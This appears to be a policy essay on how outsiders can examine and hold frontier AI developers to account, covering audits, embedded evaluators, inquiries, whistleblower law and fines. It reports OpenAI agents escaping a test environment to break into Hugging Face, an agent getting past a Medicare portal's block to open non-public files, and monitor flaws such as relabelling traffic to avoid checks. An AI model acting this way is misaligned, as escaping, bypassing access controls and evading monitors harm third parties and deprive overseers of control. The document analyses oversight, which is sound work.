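No public official has a similar duty to examine frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes private auditors, which could be companies or non-profits. They would verify developers' claims about safety and security, and compare the developers' practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

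Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor must take on trust. The table applies the levels to a hypothetical claim that a developer monitors everything its AI agents do.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely the company's information about a particular system | The monitoring works on that system, if the information is right |
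| AAL-2 | More non-public evidence, fewer of the company's own statements, and a view of the whole company | The company seems to monitor its agents generally, but might have hidden some |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions | The same, with more confidence, though serious deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to detect serious deception | The company is not hiding anything that would significantly change the result |

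AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all frontier developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so no auditor can currently confirm that a company is hiding nothing important, even if the company wants to prove it.

To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would require them to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. An official "auditor of auditors", like the board that the United States created for accountants after Enron, could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. Each audit would also state the assumptions behind its conclusions and lapse when those assumptions stopped being true,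 because a developer can change a model within days.

Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that already test AI models or could sell audits, so they stand to gain if companies adopt the idea. This is a reason to be careful with their claim that the industry needs many more auditors. Their admission that half their own scheme is currently impossible is easier to believe, because self-interest does not explain it.

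### Government testing institutes

Britain and the United States both have government bodies that test frontier models. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, inside its science and technology department. The American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department. Neither has statutory power to demand a model, so both rely on developers' agreement. A developer can refuse a test, or agree to one and withhold the information needed to interpret it.

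Their first joint test, in 2024, shows what the public can learn when everyone cooperates. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the institutes tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking and software. The model completed 90% of the hacking tasks below expert level in one category and 36% of a set meant for apprentices. It did worse than human experts on biology questions, but sometimes beat them when the testers gave it specialised software. The testers also got round its safeguards and obtained answers it should have refused to give. The institutes published these results, including the weaknesses.

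Developers sometimes publish the results of outside tests themselves. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with both governments' institutes and with private testers, and that outside assessors had received early and near-final versions of its o3 model. It said it reported their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". Readers therefore get OpenAI's account of the tests and have to trust its judgement of which findings are relevant.

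### A secret review before release

In June 2026 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a security review to this voluntary testing. The order required a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House then decided to keep the framework secret.

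The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A president cannot create such a requirement without a power that Congress has already granted, so developers may legally refuse, though refusing may be risky. De Mooy notes that in the weeks after the order the government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected users for two weeks. She thinks developers probably cooperate because they would lose more by resisting.

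De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government should review dangerous models and keep some of its tests classified, but she criticises the rest of the process. Developers cannot tell in advance which models the review covers or when the 30 days start, and they have no clear way to challenge a decision. About 100 organisations have early access to restricted models, but nobody has published how the government chooses them. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

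She points out that the government has handled this problem better before. Under its export rules for encryption, the government published how strong a product had to be before controls applied, but kept its assessment methods secret. A similar rule for AI could name the capabilities that trigger a review without revealing the tests. The government could also publish how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how many models it restricted. None of this would help an attacker, so national security is a weak reason for withholding it.

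### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its staff, systems and documents. The idea grew out of frustration with tests that let outsiders send questions to a model but see little else. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes an early test of this kind, done before GPT-4's release. The testers, then part of the Alignment Research Center, said they could not reliably judge the model's dangerous abilities without testing the final version and training it further themselves. The group later became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and is now the best-known independent tester of frontier models.

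*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that many risks depend on how a developer uses its own models, which outsiders cannot see from a distance. It proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees who assess similar risks, including access to monitoring systems, agents' logs, incident reports, staff meetings and internal messages. No source is enough alone, since staff can describe a rule that is ignored in practice, and documents can leave out widely known problems.

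Evaluators also need to see models during training, because they could miss changes if they receive only the finished model. The share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 remarked that it was being evaluated rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stage of its training. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests for deceptive AI, has found that a finished model may show no trace of scheming that testers could have detected earlier.

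METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's agents. The system checked only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The employee found that changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic, so the system no longer checked it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of the company's systems. Anthropic fixed another bug, which had left some agents unmonitored, within 24 hours of METR finding it.

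METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, carried out a similar pilot review at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's computers. They found a method that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security limits. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

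The same two organisations reviewed an incident at OpenAI that summer. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident also led to official investigations. The reviewers planned to spend two days on site but spent six. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

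These pilots are good evidence that outsiders can find serious flaws a developer has missed. A finding of no flaws is much weaker evidence that a developer is safe, because only a few people examined a few systems for a few weeks. Companies may also be more willing to invite a review when they expect it to go well. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessments, with reports at least every three months, and further investigations after serious incidents.

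### Who may publish the findings

Charnock and colleagues set out four possibilities for what the public learns about an assessment: nothing, only that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report with evidence. A contract that provides for a summary or a detailed report could also contain an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings after seeing them. If the developer did so, the public would still learn the assessment's purpose and dates.

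A veto over outside assessments might persuade nervous companies to take part. They have some reason to worry, since an American court once forced the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites scrutiny may expose itself to lawsuits that a more secretive rival avoids. But if a company could veto an assessment that found its monitoring broken, the public would hear only that independent experts had visited, which would sound reassuring. Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to remove narrowly defined secrets but not block findings.

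The pilots fell short of this. After the monitoring exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not reveal where. In the Hugging Face review, the evaluators could explain how redactions affected their findings, but OpenAI could remove anything non-public except an agreed description of the work and its terms.

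Publishing findings also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. METR's report on the March pilot describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused to fix the flaws. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to take serious findings to a named executive, then to the board or another oversight body, and in the worst cases to a government body. They accept that companies may resist that last step while assessments remain voluntary.

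### Promises since September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with the Trump administration. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce the pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI later cited the accord when announcing its own evaluators, so it may have had some influence.

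Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had received company laptops, desks and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessors have. Staff may talk to them much as they would to a colleague. The METR employees do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the details of model architecture.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These terms followed difficult negotiations. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets.

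METR is the only organisation with this much access at Anthropic. The company has created a middle tier for evaluators who receive less information but may publish without permission. At the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on those terms. Outsiders may hear both METR and SecureBio called "independent evaluators", although Anthropic can prevent only SecureBio from publishing its findings.

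The two organisations' contracts explain more of this difference than their funding does, but funding matters elsewhere. METR takes no funding from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It is funded by donations from individuals, foundations and public bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Companies have given it free computing credits in the past, which creates a conflict of interest, though a smaller one than a fee would.

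Accenture, a consulting company that helps businesses adopt AI, will also evaluate Anthropic's models. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture and has acknowledged that money from a shared pool or from government would be better. Even if Accenture is honest, it could hesitate to publish findings that might lose it a very large client.

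OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour after training. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

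Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI is a clear example of an evaluator having much less access than an employee. Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They can examine only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI selects the employees they may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

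OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it can keep supporting evidence out of the report by declining to confirm it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a training exercise rewarded a model for lying. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but not that the model had been rewarded for lying.

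Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That may happen, and the four agreements are still better than having no evaluators inside. But they fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised, because few employees are limited to speaking with colleagues on an approved list.

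### For whom the examiner works

| Examiner | Who selects it | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's test office | President and Senate | Congress | The department's records, by law | The director, apart from restricted material |
| British and American testing institutes | Governments, if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | What the developer grants | Varies, and CAISI was reportedly told to stop publishing |
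| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Federal government | Taxpayers | The model, for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Federal government, with no duty to publish |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Close to an employee's | METR, apart from narrow redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | More limited than METR's so far | Accenture's rights are more limited than METR's so far |
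| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not reported | Agreed claims, models and staff | Apollo, but OpenAI can withhold evidence |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Each company | No settled system | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |

None of the company arrangements meets all four conditions. METR comes closest because donors fund it and Anthropic cannot veto its findings, but Anthropic chose it and no law requires the company to keep it. METR also relies on developers' goodwill for access to the models it needs for its other research, and it could lose that access by being too harsh.

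Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the bank examiners whom American regulators station in the largest banks. Both spend enough time inside to notice things that a visitor would miss, but the comparison is weaker on power. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner, and the regulator can order it to change its practices. The law also sets a one-year waiting period before senior examiners can take a job at a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar waiting periods for AI evaluators, but a contract would have to impose them.

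A government examiner does not always serve the public better than a private one. Officials reviewing a model under the executive order may find a serious danger and tell only other officials. The Pentagon's test office works for the defence secretary as well as Congress, and the secretary was able to halve its staff. METR, a private charity, may well tell the public more about Anthropic than the National Security Agency does.

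An outside examiner would truly work for the public only if someone other than the company selected and paid it, and if it had the right to enter the company and to publish its findings. Of these, METR has the right to publish, under its contract with Anthropic. If METR reported next year that Anthropic's safeguards had failed and that training should stop, people outside the company would learn of the danger from a credible source, but METR could not make Anthropic stop training.

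## Inquiries and penalties

METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, so Anthropic could decline to answer its questions. Legislators, inspectors and regulators can demand answers without an invitation, and some can punish a refusal.

### Who can compel an answer

A committee of the US Congress usually starts with a letter, which a company may legally ignore. The committee can then issue a subpoena, a binding order to hand over documents or testify. A subpoena generally needs the chair's approval or a majority vote, so members of the minority party can rarely get one. The inquiry must concern something on which Congress could legislate, which includes both DARPA projects and private laboratories. Refusing to comply is contempt of Congress, a crime that carries up to a year in prison. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, former advisers to Donald Trump, each served four months for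 it in 2024.

The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute someone who defies a congressional subpoena, and it seldom prosecutes officials of its own administration. The Senate can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but the statute that allows this generally excludes federal officials acting in their official roles. A subpoena may therefore work better on a company than on an agency, although Congress can cut an agency's budget if it is dissatisfied with the agency's response.

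Inspectors general examine public programmes and the companies those programmes pay. Most cannot make people outside the government testify. They refer suspected crimes to prosecutors and report everything else to the agency head and Congress.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can investigate private developers but does not supervise DARPA. It can send a company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers and testimony, and ask a court to enforce it. State attorneys general, who also do not supervise DARPA, have similar powers under their own consumer protection laws.

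| Body | Public programmes | Companies | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees of Congress | Yes | Yes | Contempt proceedings, new laws and, for agencies, budget cuts |
| Inspectors general | Yes | Only on government contracts and grants | A report to Congress, or a referral to prosecutors |
| FTC | No | Yes | A lawsuit or a binding order |
| State attorneys general | No | Yes | A lawsuit, with penalties |
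| European Commission, under the AI Act | No | Yes, if they supply general-purpose models in the EU | A fine, or an order to withdraw a model |

### The Medicare portal

All of these powers depend on someone outside the company knowing there is something to ask about. In June 2026 a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused some information to an OpenAI agent researching medical spending. The agent got round the block and opened non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patients' records.

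The timeline comes mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs events from government emails, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The breach happened early on 19 June, eastern Australian time, when it was still 18 June in California.

| Date (2026) | Who knew | Who could ask | What could follow |
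|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Nobody, by OpenAI's account | Nobody | Nothing |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | OpenAI's managers and directors | A warning to Australia, if OpenAI chose to send one |
| 10 September | OpenAI, which emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | Services Australia, once somebody read the email | Repairs, and questions that OpenAI could decline to answer |
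| 15–19 September | Australia's signals intelligence agency, then ministers and the prime minister's office | Officials and ministers | The agency took the portal offline on 15 September |
| 24 September | The public, after the prime minister announced the breach | Journalists, voters and Parliament | A taskforce and a forensic investigation |
| 6 October | The public | A parliamentary committee, face to face | Recommendations for new laws, and bad publicity |
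| 23 November | The public, which could now read the government's emails | Parliament | Questions about the government's own delays |

Australia learned of the breach 84 days after it happened, and OpenAI had known about it for at least 29 of those days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He apologised and said OpenAI would now notify victims immediately, even if it had only partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it by email.

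The committee chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", so the hearing included a judgement as well as an explanation and questions. The consequences were much weaker. Australian parliamentary committees can normally summon witnesses, and Parliament can fine or imprison people for contempt, but a summons has little force against somebody in California. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent Kwon.

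The government was also considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. A prosecution would be difficult, because computer crime offences usually require a person who intended the unauthorised access, and OpenAI says nobody intended what its model did. Ministers are considering a duty to report AI security incidents, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome. The government is also planning AI safety legislation for 2027.

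At the hearing, Kwon said that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to improve alignment, meaning how well models do what people intend, had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". No disclosure law requires OpenAI to report this share. Kwon did not define what counted towards it, and nobody has checked the figure.

The government also handled the breach poorly. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. Staff at first rated the incident as low impact, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing for nine days. The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without the government's agreement.

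The public can follow the government's mistakes almost hour by hour because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the documents and a minister released almost 100 pages of them. Nobody has obtained OpenAI's internal messages from the four weeks between 12 August and 10 September, when its staff knew about the breach and Australia did not, so the public relies on Kwon's explanation of the company's mistakes.

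### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old tests after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. In August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their independent assessment.

The assessment found that about 700 agents that were supposed to be working separately had taken part in the attack. The reviewers looked mainly at events between 7 and 13 July. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), they did not examine how OpenAI had run its own investigation or establish when the company first knew that its agents were misbehaving.

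House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked Altman for a briefing on 31 July, saying that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. Representative Greg Casar asked for the agents' logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August by referring him to its published reports and a conference presentation. The Office of Representative Casar (2026) called this reply "insufficient" because it did not include the logs. Casar could not subpoena them because he is a Democrat and Republicans controlled the House.

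Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident on 9 September. He put 16 questions to the company and asked for records by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He accused OpenAI of letting its tests continue after it knew that the agents were behaving badly. On the same day, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) objected to OpenAI's reported restrictions on the independent audit. OpenAI responded that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed account, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

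A United Nations scientific panel on AI has since partly answered Hawley's main question. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) summarises the panel's September brief, which found that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. If so, OpenAI missed a warning, which is a less serious charge than knowingly ignoring one. Internal messages could settle which it was, but it would take a subpoena, not a letter, to force OpenAI to produce them.

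### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC does have the power to demand such messages. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI organisations. The inquiry began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that it asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. More organisations will receive demands later.

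Twelve days later, on the day Anthropic published its prospectus, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name the companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

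The FTC can compel companies to answer questions, but it has to judge their conduct by consumer protection law. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something important to them. It is unfair if it causes them substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to others do not outweigh. The FTC could act against a developer that advertised its agents as secure while knowing they were not, but would find it harder to act against one that was open about a reckless experiment. For most first offences, it cannot impose a fine. It can obtain an order forbidding the conduct and seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

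The public may learn little for a long time. Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that federal law exempts documents companies produce in response to these demands from freedom-of-information requests, and that the FTC has not said whether it has found any violations. If the FTC closes the case without an announcement, the evidence may never become public.

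There are also reasons to worry about the investigation's independence. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, and the administration has been fighting Anthropic in court since March. Anthropic told investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny, a claim that serves its interests but isn't implausible. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC is also looking at METR. Officials could reasonably ask an evaluator how it protects its independence. But if evaluators expect a subpoena after publishing unfavourable findings about a developer, fewer of them may want to do evaluations.

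Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the suit relies on consumer protection laws. If the states win, a court could impose penalties for harm to people who used a finished product.

### What the new Congress has promised

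Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January 2027 they will chair every committee, so the party of members like Casar, who could only write letters in 2026, will be able to issue subpoenas. Senator Ed Markey jokingly suggested that Democrats would issue a large number of them.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democrats' promises to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, how federal agencies use AI for surveillance and how the administration handled chip exports. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI. Some incoming chairs are lobbying against one because it would take subjects away from their own committees. Members of both parties have also formed an AI Safety and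 Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond quickly to incidents, but as an informal group it cannot issue subpoenas.

Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, one of the promised laws, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

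Investigations are the easiest of these promises to keep, because the Democrats can hold hearings with only their own majority. To pass a bill, they normally need 60 votes in the Senate and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, none of which they have on their own. Before the election, King & Spalding predicted in *Where do we go from here* (2026) that a Democratic House would first demand documents from federal agencies, meet resistance, and then turn to companies for the same information. The firm advises companies on such investigations, so it has an interest in alarming them, but its prediction fits the way subpoenas work.

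### Insiders

Investigators often learn from employees what to ask for. In May 2024 *Vox* revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. After the story appeared, Altman apologised and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements' ban on criticism. It said it had never taken anyone's shares.

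California's SB 53 protects some of the people who might report a danger. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Anthropic listed these protections among its reasons for supporting the bill.

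The special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the training computers and notices that someone has switched off the monitoring probably isn't covered, and neither is a contractor. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer if she reported a suspected violation of the law to the government, but she might not know whether what she saw was a violation. Neither law gives her a clear right to take the evidence to a journalist.

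EU law is broader in some ways. Its whistleblower directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. People can go to the press under certain conditions, such as an imminent danger to the public. The European Commission's AI Office runs an anonymous reporting channel. But the directive covers only reports of breaches of EU law, and an engineer working in San Francisco probably could not rely on it if her employer dismissed her.

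In the United States, federal whistleblower protection for AI workers is still only a bill. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover employees and contractors who report serious dangers as well as violations, and would void agreements that waive those rights. A worker fired for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay.

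Until Congress passes a broader law, some federal protection for whistleblowers depends on where their employer's money comes from. Federal employees, and people working for a company on a government contract or grant, are protected when they report a substantial danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Anthropic's staff also gained protection for reporting fraud against shareholders when the company listed its shares. This protects an employee who tells the Securities and Exchange Commission that the prospectus misdescribed a safety test, but not one who reports an alarming test that the prospectus described accurately.

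### What a fine would cost

California can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York's maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher.

These maximums can be compared with Anthropic's revenue. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa con los resultados* (2026) reports revenue of $33.242 billion for the first nine months of 2026. About $16.96 billion of that came in the third quarter, an average of $184 million a day over 92 days. At that rate, Anthropic takes in about $128,000 a minute, and a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes' revenue.

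The EU's maximum fine depends on the previous year's revenue. Mint reported revenue of $4.59 billion for 2025, so a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million. If fourth-quarter revenue in 2026 only matches the third quarter's, the year's total will be about $50.2 billion and the maximum fine in 2027 will rise to $1.5 billion.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time to earn it at the third-quarter rate |
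|---|---|---|
| California per violation, or New York for a first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU, imposed in 2026 | $138 million | 18 hours |
| EU, imposed in 2027 | about $1.5 billion | 8 days |

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose Anthropic could release a model a week early by skipping a promised test, and doing so raised its revenue for the week by 1%, or about $13 million. A $1 million fine would not outweigh that gain even if it were certain, but the EU's maximum fine for 2027 would outweigh it even if the chance of paying were only 1%.

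The state penalties look a little stronger if a court counts many violations. Fifty violations in California could bring penalties of up to $50 million, still under seven hours' revenue. The EU maximum overstates the likely fine, because regulators rarely impose it. The largest fine under Europe's privacy law, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was just over a quarter of what the law allowed. A company would also face legal bills and worried customers, which may matter more to it than a small fine.

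A company that pays even a very large fine keeps its model, staff and plans. By contrast, DARPA had to stop work on Total Information Awareness when Congress cancelled it, though nobody had to pay a penalty. The nearest equivalent for a company is an order to delete a model. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum settled an FTC case by agreeing to delete facial recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. The FTC has used this remedy against companies that misused people's data, but it would need a new legal argument to order deletion because a model was too dangerous.

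### Who can stop a training run

A court could halt an AI training run that broke the law, for example because the developer had stolen the data. But no American statute makes it illegal to train a model merely because it might be dangerous, and no federal agency issues training licences that it could withdraw. Rosenbacke and colleagues slightly overstate the limits on outsiders when they say that, at most AI laboratories, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

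In June, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that kept the finished models off the market, and Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the controls (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could still train other models. A president might try to stop training with emergency powers, but nobody has tested this in court, and a developer would almost certainly sue.

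A developer could obey a European order to withdraw a model and continue training in Texas. The attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's restructuring cannot veto training runs. SpaceXAI may have more practical power over Anthropic than any of these officials, because from early 2027 it can end its computing contract with Anthropic. It would not have to explain that business decision to the public.

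Some proposals would give the government explicit power to halt AI development or deployment. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in September 2026 to ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, with Casar sponsoring the House version. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has proposed a narrower power, which Lau and colleagues describe as authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That power would not cover training, although a model can do harm before its developer releases it, as happened when agents still in testing broke into Hugging Face.

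Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a smaller first step, in which each company would name the person who can stop a system, say when that person got the authority, publish figures on how often people challenged or stopped decisions, and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop the system. Contracts and laws giving outsiders a similar power would come later. The first step is voluntary, so a company could abandon it as easily as Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause. It would still be harder to fake than most promises, because a company that had never tested this power would have to admit it.

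The best argument against a government power to halt training is that officials might misuse it. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Gillibrand's office, complains that the administration restricts models through a "black-box" process and warns that foreign and American customers may switch to Chinese models they consider more dependable. A president could use the same power to punish a developer that had refused to work with the armed forces. Legislators could reduce this danger by publishing the grounds for a halt, limiting how long it lasts and letting the developer appeal quickly to a court.

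No federal law yet specifically gives US officials the power to stop an AI training run. If METR warned that a run at Anthropic was out of control, the company's executives and directors would have clear legal authority to end it, but federal officials would first have to find an existing law that let them do so.

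## Whether privately funded research should answer to the public

Suppose the runaway training run happened at a federal laboratory instead of at Anthropic, with the same model, the same safeguards and the same chance, say one in a thousand, that the model will help somebody release a deadly virus. The energy secretary could order the laboratory to stop, and Congress could refuse to pay for another run. Someone with no connection to either organisation would face the same danger from both, but could vote only against the people responsible for the laboratory.

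Some of the extra scrutiny of the laboratory makes sense, because taxpayers are entitled to ask whether it overpaid for its chips, and citizens have a claim to influence work that officials do in their name. But these reasons are unrelated to the virus. If its danger justifies inspecting the laboratory, it also justifies inspecting the company.

American law is inconsistent about whether privately funded research should answer to the public. A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a reactor, while the Energy Department mostly regulates its own reactors, so private reactors get more independent oversight. Scrutiny of research on dangerous viruses has depended on who funded it. In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS deadlier or more contagious, and the pause lasted until December 2017.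 The government asked privately funded laboratories to pause as well, but they could legally carry on.

The case for making private developers answer to the public has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Those who hold great power over others owe them a justification and some means of contesting how they use it.
2. Frontier developers hold such power.
3. Markets, liability law and the press do not supply that means.
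4. Therefore some public forum should.

### Power that people can contest

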